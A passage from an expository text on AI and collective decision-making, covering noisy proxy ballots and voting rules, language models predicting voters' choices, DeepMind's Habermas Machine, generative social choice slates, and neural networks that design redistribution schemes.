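Kahng and colleagues used the food project to ask which voting rule a group should apply to ballots that are partly wrong. They modelled the mistakes with the Mallows distribution. If a person's true ranking is $\sigma^*$, the proxy predicts the ranking $\sigma$ with probability

$$\Pr(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\varphi$ sets the amount of noise, from almost none near 0 to a completely random ranking at 1. A proxy puts two neighbouring options in the right order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$, and does better on options that are further apart.

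Their theorem shows that the chance of the predicted ballots putting two options in the wrong order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows, provided that the proxies are right more than half the time and the options' average Borda scores differ by a large enough margin. The necessary margin depends on how accurate the proxies are and how far apart the options in the training questions were. Most mistakes move an option by only a few places, which changes its score by only a few points, and mistakes on different ballots tend to cancel out.

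Rules based on pairwise majorities, such as Copeland, have no such protection. Suppose 55 voters rank five options A, B, C, D, E and 45 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating every other option by 55 to 45. Now suppose proxies cast the votes, and they order neighbouring options correctly 70% of the time. A and B are neighbours for the 55, so 16 or 17 of those proxies wrongly put B ahead of A. For the other 45, A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking, so only about three proxies get them the wrong way round. B is therefore expected to beat A by about 59 to 41, and adding more voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain. Kahng and colleagues prove that, at any level of noise, there is an example of this kind in which every rule that follows pairwise majorities when they form a consistent ranking gives the wrong result.

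Borda is robust in this election, in the sense that it produces the same result on predicted ballots as on true ones, but only because it never elects A. B has 345 points to A's 220 on the true ballots and stays well ahead on the predicted ones. Anyone who sides with Condorcet will object that Borda reliably elects an option that 55 of the 100 voters rank below A.

The simulations are encouraging for groups that accept Borda. With 100 voters and 40 options, Borda never reversed a pair when the noise parameter $\varphi$ was 0.3 or lower, even though proxies at 0.3 misorder neighbouring options 23% of the time. Borda did make mistakes with more noise, but they quickly became rare as the gap between the true scores widened. Kahng and colleagues estimate that the proxies in the food project were right about 90% of the time on average.

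The theorem assumes that mistakes scatter at random around each person's true ranking. If the proxies share a bias, such as underrating small charities, every ballot repeats the mistake and a larger electorate doesn't help. Borda also offers no protection in a yes-or-no vote, because with two options it is the same as majority rule.

### Language models as proxies

A weighted sum works only if someone first describes every option by the same few factors. Language models can read a policy proposal directly, so virtual democracy can cover a much wider range of questions. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this with 67 proposals from the programmes of candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, mainly Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. On a public website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs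 of proposals, or about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on these choices: GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. Each training example gave a volunteer's political leaning, age, sex, education and location, along with the proposal they preferred. The models learned from half of the volunteers and then predicted the choices of the other half.

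These proxies were less personal than the ones in Pittsburgh. In the main test, the models received a volunteer's demographic profile but none of that volunteer's own choices, so two people with the same profile would get the same vote. Even so, LLaMA-2 was right 77% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral and Falcon 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a dissertation, reprints the study with the same six models. They are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. Even among the six, newer models weren't always better, since LLaMA-2 beat LLaMA-3.

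Gudiño and his co-authors compared the models with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing voters always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals over a proposal from outside his programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, while the rule predicted 71%. In all three exceptions, left-wing volunteers chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. These exceptions matter because the case for voting on single proposals depends on people who don't follow their party on everything.

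The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where a party-line rule can't choose between them. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models capture more than a left-right divide. But they may only have learned which proposals are popular with everybody. A tougher benchmark would be a rule that always predicts the more popular of the two proposals.

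The order of the options also affected the answers. Before fine-tuning, the models always chose the first proposal. After fine-tuning on each pair in both orders, some models still chose the same proposal in both orders less than 70% of the time. A proxy like this violates neutrality even before the votes are counted. *LLM Voting* (2024) also found order effects when it compared language models with people in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which local projects to fund. People also tend to favour the first or last items on a list, but the study did not test for this in its human data, so it does not show whether the models were worse.

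In the same study, giving a model a persona, a short description of the person it should imitate, brought its choice of topics closer to that of human voters but made its balance between self-interest and concern for others less like theirs. A proxy can therefore correctly predict that a cyclist likes cycle lanes but wrongly predict how readily the cyclist would give them up for a playground across town.

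### Filling in a small sample

A group may care less about each person's vote than about the total. Gudiño-Rosero reports a test of this, in which the models filled in the missing votes of a larger population. The measure was each proposal's win rate, a version of the Borda score for incomplete ballots:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. The researchers calculated win rates from a random sample of volunteers, then calculated them again after adding predicted votes for a fifth of the remaining volunteers. They checked how closely each set of win rates tracked those of all 267 people.

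With a sample of 5%, or about 13 people, the real votes alone gave an $R^2$ of about 30%, where 100% means a perfect correlation with the full results. Adding predicted votes raised it to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain shrank to 7 to 10 points. Gudiño-Rosero considers the method effective for samples below about 30%. The gain was larger when the model also had some of each volunteer's own choices. Combining the six models' predictions by vote did no better than using a single model, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

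### When some people are harder to predict

All six models predicted left-wing volunteers better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. The sample contained more left-wing volunteers, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them. The effect of such a gap on a vote is easy to work out. If a share $s$ of a large group supports a proposal, and the proxies are right about supporters with probability $a_S$ and about opponents with probability $a_O$, the predicted support is

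$$q = s\,a_S + (1-s)(1-a_O)$$

Suppose first that 60% support the proposal and the proxies are 75% accurate for everyone. Out of every 100 people, they correctly predict 45 supporters and mistake 10 opponents for supporters, for a total of 55%. The majority still wins, but its lead falls from 20 points to 10. In a large group, errors that are equally common on both sides always shrink the lead without reversing it. In a group of 100 whose proxies err independently, the predicted vote would still go the wrong way about one time in ten. The $R^2$ in the Brazilian study does not reflect this shrinkage, because predicted and actual support would still be perfectly correlated if every proposal's distance from 50% were halved.

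Now suppose that 55% support the proposal, and the proxies are 70% accurate for supporters and 90% accurate for opponents. Out of every 100 voters, they correctly identify 38.5 supporters and mistake 4.5 opponents for supporters, so predicted support is 43% and the proposal fails. These proxies are 79% accurate overall, which is better than the previous ones, yet they reverse the result. At these accuracy rates, a proposal would need the support of more than two thirds of the group to pass the predicted vote. The pairwise rules in Kahng and colleagues' example failed for the same reason, since A's supporters were harder to predict on the choice between A and B than its opponents were.

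Even an unprejudiced model can be wrong more often about some groups than others if it knows only each person's profile and predicts the most likely answer. In a hypothetical town, 60% of people fit one profile and favour a proposal by 55 to 45, while the other 40% fit another and oppose it by 90 to 10. Real support is 37%, but the model predicts yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so the proposal passes with 60%. The model still predicts 69% of individual votes correctly, the same accuracy as Mistral and Falcon had in Brazil.

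The town could correct the total by having the model draw each vote at random, with 55% of the first group voting yes and 10% of the second. Predicted support would then be correct, at 37%, but the share of individual votes predicted correctly would fall to about 63%. *LLM Voting* found a similar trade-off when it varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. More varied votes came with lower accuracy. A developer who chooses proxies by accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose ones that leave out minority votes within each profile.

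If a group knows both accuracy rates, it can correct the total by solving the formula for $s$. In the example that flipped, (0.43 − 0.10) / 0.60 recovers the true 55%. The correction doesn't correct individual votes, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in the estimates. It also needs real votes from people on both sides of that question, because a model that is accurate about taxes may not be accurate about policing.

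## Can a language model write a position that a group endorses?

A proxy model can vote on any option, including one that didn't exist when the group first met. A language model can therefore write many possible statements, and the group only has to read the few that its members' proxies rank highest.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine on this principle, to help people who disagree about politics find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

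### One session with the Habermas Machine

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words and usually include some reasons.

A language model then reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. It is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, that the researchers trained further on statements earlier groups had rated highly. A second model, a reward model with 1.4 billion weights, uses each person's written opinion to score how much that person is likely to agree with each candidate. Ranking the candidates by score produces a predicted ballot for that person. A program counts the predicted ballots with the Schulze rule, a voting method explained below, and keeps the winner. In the experiments, the system repeated this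 procedure several times so that people had more than one statement to compare.

The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner from their rankings. Each person then writes a private critique of the winner. The models use the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

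Predicted votes therefore select the statements the group reads, and the group then votes on which to endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a later essay on the system, attributes most of the machine's success to the simulated election, based on experiments that removed one component at a time. But predicted votes are proxies and can be wrong. The essay warns that a reward model may misjudge people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. A statement they would have liked could lose the simulated election, and they would never know it had existed.

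### The Schulze rule

If one model writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions, some will probably be near-duplicates, which many voting rules handle badly. Suppose three people prefer draft X to draft Y, and two prefer Y to X. X wins under the Borda count by 3 points to 2. Now the model adds Z, a slightly worse copy of Y. The first three people rank the drafts X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. Y now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Under plurality, near-duplicates instead hurt each other's chances by splitting their supporters' votes.

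The Schulze rule avoids both problems. It compares the options two at a time and elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, which in this case is X. When the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories. Suppose nine people rank three drafts like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A chain of victories is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 7, while the only chain from B back to A runs through C and has a strength of 5. A wins because it has the stronger chain against each rival. With three options, this is the same as ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle.

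### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after hearing critiques. The machine therefore writes somewhat better first drafts than motivated amateurs. A professional mediator who can ask follow-up questions and try again would be a harder test.

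The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105. Length affected the ratings, but the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement when the researchers controlled for it. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Tessler and colleagues nonetheless list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages in their summary, perhaps because the raters thought the human mediators were more likely to insert their own opinions.

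The critiques improved the statements. In three further samples totaling 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine produced some of the new statements without using them. Participants ranked the statements made with the critiques above those made without them.

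People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side of the question minus the percentage on the minority side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points over a session. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

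Agreement did not change among 372 people in other groups who read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement. The statement evidently increased agreement, but it may not matter who writes it. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence on questions where participants had preferred the human mediator's statement.

The treatment of minority views is harder to measure. The researchers used a program that turns any text into 768 numbers, and drew a line from the numbers for a plain "disagree" sentence to those for a plain "agree" sentence. Every opinion and group statement then has a position on that line. If the majority's opinions average 1 and the minority's average 0, a group statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The machine's first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, in line with their average 29% share of the group. After the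 critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing on 29% to 32% of questions and the minority on 20% to 26%.

This is evidence that dissenters' critiques affect the text, but the measure is crude. Positions along the line account for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance. They also show which way a statement leans, but not whether it contains the minority's reasons. A statement that avoided the question could land in the middle and appear to give the minority a weight of one half.

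The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that has run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose as before, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

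Tessler and colleagues checked whether these shifts followed a slant in the machine's statements and found no significant link. However, every group in the assembly used the machine, so the trial can't show whether the same people would have shifted the same way after an ordinary discussion. The trial also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The machine doesn't check facts, so if participants are badly informed, the group's statement may be too.

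Chinchilla dates from 2022. The researchers found that their specially trained version did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they had only given instructions. Both models are now long out of date, so the 56% doesn't measure what a current system could achieve.

### Agreement without discussion

Participants in these sessions never talked to each other. Each interacted privately with the machine. This is called caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets the parties one by one and then makes a proposal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes the machine as a tool for generating agreement among people with opposing political positions, and examines the norms and values its designers built into it.

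Agreement and deliberation are different goals. For deliberative democrats, an agreement has value because people reached it by giving each other reasons and answering objections. The machine is trained to produce text that people endorse, regardless of why they endorse it. People can endorse a statement because it sets out a real overlap between their views, because it persuades some of them, or because it leaves out the point in dispute.

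Leaving out the point in dispute is the most worrying of these. A group divided over lowering the voting age to 16 might unanimously endorse a statement that young people deserve a greater say in politics and that any reform needs careful thought. Both sides can accept it because it leaves open whether to lower the age. If a council later quotes it as the residents' agreed position, the record won't show that they disagreed.

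Others object that participants lose something by not meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the experiments, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

In their essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between people, but argue that it reduces the pressure to say what others want to hear. Participants in the experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The essay uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement can therefore record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the next meeting an agenda. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals for people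 to amend, approve or reject, and say that it isn't meant to produce binding policy by itself.

This is a good reply to the objection that the machine forces people into a consensus, but a less convincing one to the objection that it hides disagreement. A statement can describe what divides the group, but the training target rewards this only if members endorse that statement more than a vaguer one. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that the same approach might produce short, bland statements when the group is large.

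For large groups, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But suppose 100 residents hold a dissenting view. If one sits at each table, every statement will reflect a majority of nine to one, and the later stages will start from texts that all favor the majority. If the dissenters sit together, ten tables' statements will represent their view. The seating plan could therefore change the outcome, much as the boundaries of electoral districts can.

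### Writing a slate instead of a single text

A group can also keep its disagreements visible by asking for several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process that produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Each statement represents an equal share of the group.

The process puts two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query names a person *i* and a statement $\alpha$, and asks for $u_i(\alpha)$, a number for how well the statement captures that person's view. This is the job of a proxy model. A generative query names a set of people *S* and a number *r*, and asks for a new statement:

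$$\mathrm{GEN}(S, r) = \underset{\alpha \in \mathcal{U}}{\arg\max}\; \max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all possible statements on the topic, and $\max_{(r)}$ gives the *r*-th highest number. If *r* is 1, the best answer to the query is a statement that suits one person perfectly. If *r* is the number of people in the set, the best answer is the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, which is close to a consensus text.

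Suppose 100 people want five statements. The process first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the procedure with the remaining 80. After five rounds, each person is matched to one of the five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies an axiom they call *balanced justified representation*. A slate of five statements violates this axiom if at least 20 people all rate some other statement, written or unwritten, at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below that level.

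To prove this, suppose 20 people did have such a complaint, and consider the first of them whom the process set aside. At that moment all 20 were still waiting, so a statement existed that 20 people rated at the required level. The query returns the best statement available, so everyone set aside with the chosen statement also rated it at that level or higher. The first person therefore has no complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

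Among people who share a view, therefore, at most 19 can be left with a worse statement than the one they could have agreed on. If 60 people share the view, at least 41 of them get a statement that represents them as well as that one. If only 20 share it, the axiom guarantees this for just one of them, and it guarantees nothing for a group of 15.

The proof also relies on the model answering every query perfectly. It must predict exactly how every person would rate any statement, and find the best of all possible statements. Each generative query may also need to cover everyone's opinions at once, which a model can't do for a large enough population. Fish and colleagues show that if each query covers at most an eighth of the people, guaranteeing the axiom can take an exponential number of queries. But that result relies on contrived preferences. If people's opinions have some structure, for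 example because they vary along a few dimensions such as how religious or secular they are, the process can use random samples and still satisfy the axiom with high probability. The sample size needed depends on the number of statements and the complexity of opinion, but not on the number of people.

### Five statements on abortion

To test the process, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024. The participants described their views in their own words and rated how well some example statements captured those views, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

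OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries. When the researchers hid one of a person's ratings and had the model predict it, its prediction was off by 0.93 levels on average. Given two ratings that differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did worse at generative queries because it had difficulty identifying people who might agree with each other. The researchers therefore used a clustering program to find like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

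Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

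These figures are impressive, but they were helped by the choice of assignment, which used the same ratings that the researchers then reported. A more informative comparison is with a much simpler method, in which the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original responses in a single prompt and told it to write five representative statements. Those statements satisfied 78 people to the same standard, and three people rated theirs below "well". The elaborate process therefore satisfied six more people in 100, on a topic where the main camps are already well known.

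The researchers also looked for the largest group with a shared complaint about each slate, using the statements on the other slate as alternatives. The largest group had five people for their own slate and nine for the simple one. A violation requires a group of 20, so neither slate failed. But this search covered only five alternatives, and the axiom applies to every statement anyone could write.

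### A word budget and room for error

A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), made two changes. First, the group now sets a total number of words instead of a number of statements, and each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, 40 people who share a view control 80 words, which the process can use for one detailed statement or several short ones. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the benefit with nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Giving both opinions statements of the same length would be misleading. Under the new version of the axiom, the first opinion gets nine tenths of the words.

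Second, the guarantee no longer requires perfect answers. Predicted ratings may be off by up to $\beta$. The generative query may misjudge people's ratings by up to $\delta$, search only among statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length, and find a statement with as little as a fraction $\gamma$ of the greatest possible support. With these errors, the process rules out complaints only from groups that are at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large as before and whose members' assigned statements all fall more than $2\beta + \delta$ below the agreed level. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.9, a group that previously needed 20 people to be protected now needs 28.

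Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on the $2\beta + \delta$ part of the guarantee. But $\beta$ is the *largest* error for any person and any statement, while experiments usually report the average error. On a six-point scale, a single prediction that is off by three points sets $\beta$ to 3. The guarantee then rules out only gaps of more than six points, which can't occur on that scale.

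The researchers built a working version called PROSE, also on GPT-4o, which needs only some text from each person. They ran it on three sets of online drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. On all four datasets it scored higher than the other methods, which included a single prompt and a version that fixed the number of statements at five. Its average score ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled still gave some group a valid complaint, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

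But nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought of the slates. Instead, GPT-4o predicted all their ratings. Boehmer and colleagues used a different prompt from the one inside PROSE to avoid giving PROSE an advantage, and they report that the two prompts' predictions correlate only weakly. At least one of the prompts must therefore be poor at predicting what people would say. This makes the abortion pilot better evidence for slates, even though the newer process has the more realistic theory.

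### Choosing between a consensus and a slate

Suppose 100 residents discuss traffic in their town. Sixty want a bypass, 25 oppose it, and 15 want more buses and don't care about the bypass. A consensus text might call for better transport that respects local neighbourhoods, which nearly everyone could endorse. A slate of five statements would probably have three for the bypass and one against, which together account for 80 people. The last statement has to cover the other five opponents and the 15 bus supporters. The process chooses that statement to make the least satisfied of these 20 people as satisfied as possible, so it will tend to produce a compromise, which could be as vague as the text the slate was meant to avoid.

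The bus supporters do better under a word budget. If the slate has 160 words, they control 24 of them, which is enough for a sentence of their own.

Fish and colleagues require each person to have one statement that captures their whole view. They considered letting several statements each represent part of a person's view, but concluded that this would produce vague, inoffensive slates that reveal little about what people think. A council that wants to know how opinion divides therefore learns more from a slate than from a consensus text.

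Some groups, however, need a single text. The parties to a contract or treaty have to sign the same words, and a list of incompatible positions doesn't give them a text they can all sign. The Habermas Machine is better suited to this, and its rounds of critique let members object before they sign. Writing a single statement also gives the model more power, because a council can adopt an agreed statement unchanged, whereas someone still has to choose between the positions on a slate.

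Both methods can let people check the model's work. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and that the group adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a valid complaint. This would also limit the damage from a manipulated model. In the Habermas Machine's sessions, people voted only on statements the machine had written. Adding a group member's statement to the final ballot, along with an option to reject them all, would take little effort and make an endorsement stronger evidence of the group's support.

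## Can a network design rules that people vote for?

Before the Habermas Machine learned to write statements that people endorse, researchers at the same company had similarly used people's approval to design a rule about money. This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of an auction or a tax system, under which self-interested people reach a good result. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had a neural network design the rule and rewarded it for winning votes.

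### The investment game

Four people play online for ten rounds. In each round, one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins, and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution scheme divides it among the players.

The researchers compared three standard schemes. The strict egalitarian scheme pays everyone the same. The libertarian scheme pays people in proportion to the coins they put in. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays them in proportion to the *fraction* of their own coins that they put in. Suppose the head player contributes half of 10 coins, two others contribute both of their 2 coins, and the last contributes nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4, and the schemes divide it like this:

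| Player | Starts with | Contributes | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 8 | 2.88 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Each scheme has a weakness. With equal payouts, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and so earns more by keeping everything and sharing in what the others contribute. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this scheme fell over the rounds. Contributions rose under the libertarian scheme, but that scheme preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian scheme, the poorer players learned to contribute, but the head player, who loses money by contributing, never increased their contributions.

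### Training a network to win votes

Training takes millions of games, too many for people to play. Koster and colleagues therefore used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train virtual players, networks that predict what a person will contribute next. The virtual players also vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by their starting coins. A virtual player adds up this ratio over all ten rounds under schemes A and B, and votes for A with probability

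$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(\mathrm{rpay}^A - \mathrm{rpay}^B)}}$$

where $\mathrm{rpay}$ is the total for each scheme. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 80%.

A second network designs the scheme. It takes in everyone's starting coins and contributions for the round and outputs each player's share of the fund. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts the network's weights to increase a reward. The reward was the number of virtual votes the network won against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which was the strongest standard scheme in an earlier simulated tournament. Training took about five million simulated games under the network's own scheme. The network is designed to treat players alike and has no memory of earlier rounds, which keeps the finished scheme simple enough to describe in words.

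### The elections

New groups of four people played ten rounds under the learned scheme and ten under a rival, with the two labelled only as referees A and B. Each player then voted for the scheme they wanted in a final game for extra pay, and a lottery weighted by the group's votes chose the scheme.

| Rival scheme | Votes cast | Share for the learned scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
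| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Network trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned scheme is close to the liberal egalitarian one, since both reward people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. The main difference is that the learned scheme pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. This similarity may explain why the third result is so narrow. In the most unequal games, where three players started with 2 coins each, the learned scheme got only 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which is statistically a tie.

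The fourth rival came from a network trained with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. It learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. But when real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players started with 10 coins, this network did as well as the one trained on human data, so the human data mattered only when wealth was unequal.

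The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant than the network to give the rich player a low payout, and they under-rewarded poorer players who gave generously. They had seen far fewer games than the network, so this comparison doesn't show how well an experienced referee would do.

### How a popular rule can sacrifice a minority

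A network rewarded for votes is not penalized for how badly the losing side does. Suppose four people each start every round with 10 coins, and the fund pays out 16 coins per round whatever they do. An equal split gives them 4 each. A rival scheme pays out the same total but gives three of them 5 coins and the fourth only 1. Under the voting formula, each of the three has an 80% chance of preferring the rival and the fourth has about a 1% chance, so the rival's expected share of the vote is 61%.

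If the scheme then takes the fourth person's last coin and shares it among the others, its expected share of the vote rises to 65%. The fourth person was already almost certain to vote against the scheme, so taking the coin loses it about a hundredth of a vote.

In the actual game, the head player could respond to neglect by withholding contributions. With starting amounts of 10, 2, 2 and 2, that player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, so the network learned not to neglect them because doing so would shrink the fund. A minority with little to contribute has no such leverage. The learned scheme also pays almost nothing to people who give too little, whatever their reason, and a real society, unlike the game, includes people who are unable to contribute.

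Koster and colleagues discuss this danger, known as the tyranny of the majority. They consider it less serious in their game because, as in real income distributions, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. That reason applies only when the rich are the minority. They acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere, and suggest changing the training objective to prevent this, much as laws protect minorities. In the example, subtracting one vote for each coin by which the worst-off person falls short of 4 would make the equal split the best scheme again. But somebody would have to choose the size of the penalty, and the majority might vote against it.

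### Rewarding earnings instead of votes

Members of the same group later changed the objective. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to maximise the players' total earnings from a shared resource. The resource is a pool that starts with 200 units and can never exceed that amount. A manager allocates some or all of the pool to four players. Each player keeps part of the allocation and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The game ends if the pool is empty. The full dataset covers 4,952 people.

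In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four managers. When the manager gave everyone the same amount, people kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. When it allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds. In every one of those games, though, at least one player had stopped receiving units by the end, because anyone who returned nothing in one round was given nothing to return in later rounds.

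The network produced total earnings about 150% higher than the proportional manager's and distributed them more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the network and just under 0.4 under the proportional manager. The gain in inclusion was less clear. About 14 of the network's 40 games ended with all four players active, compared with 12 under a simple half-and-half mix of equal and proportional allocation.

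The network had learned to be generous when the pool was full and strict when it was low. It cut off people who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a larger offer. The researchers turned the first of these habits into a formula that people can read:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

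Here $R$ is the size of the pool, $c_i$ is what player *i* returned last time and $e_i$ is the new allocation. When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, only about a third of the pool is shared equally, and at 180 a tenth is.

In a second experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the network did, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the network on the additional data and ran 80 groups under each manager. The new network earned more than the formula, but players still preferred the formula. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and wanted to play with it again. The instructions probably contributed, because they explained how the formula worked but described only the network's goal. Even so, a network trained to make a group prosperous may not win the group's approval.

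The result also suggests a safer way to use such networks, which is to have them find an idea that people can turn into a readable rule and then accept or reject. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also distils a trained planner into simple allocation rules, using larger populations in which each player interacts only with neighbours in a network. Its players are simulated, so it adds no evidence about what people would vote for.

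### Rewarding representation

Participatory budgeting allows a direct comparison between popularity and other objectives. Suppose a town can afford three of five projects that cost the same. Sixty residents in the north approve A, B and C, and forty in the south approve D and E.

| Funded projects | Total approvals | Residents with at least one project | Proportional approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
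| A, B, C | 180 | 60 | 110 |
| A, B, D | 160 | 100 | 130 |
| A, D, E | 140 | 100 | 120 |

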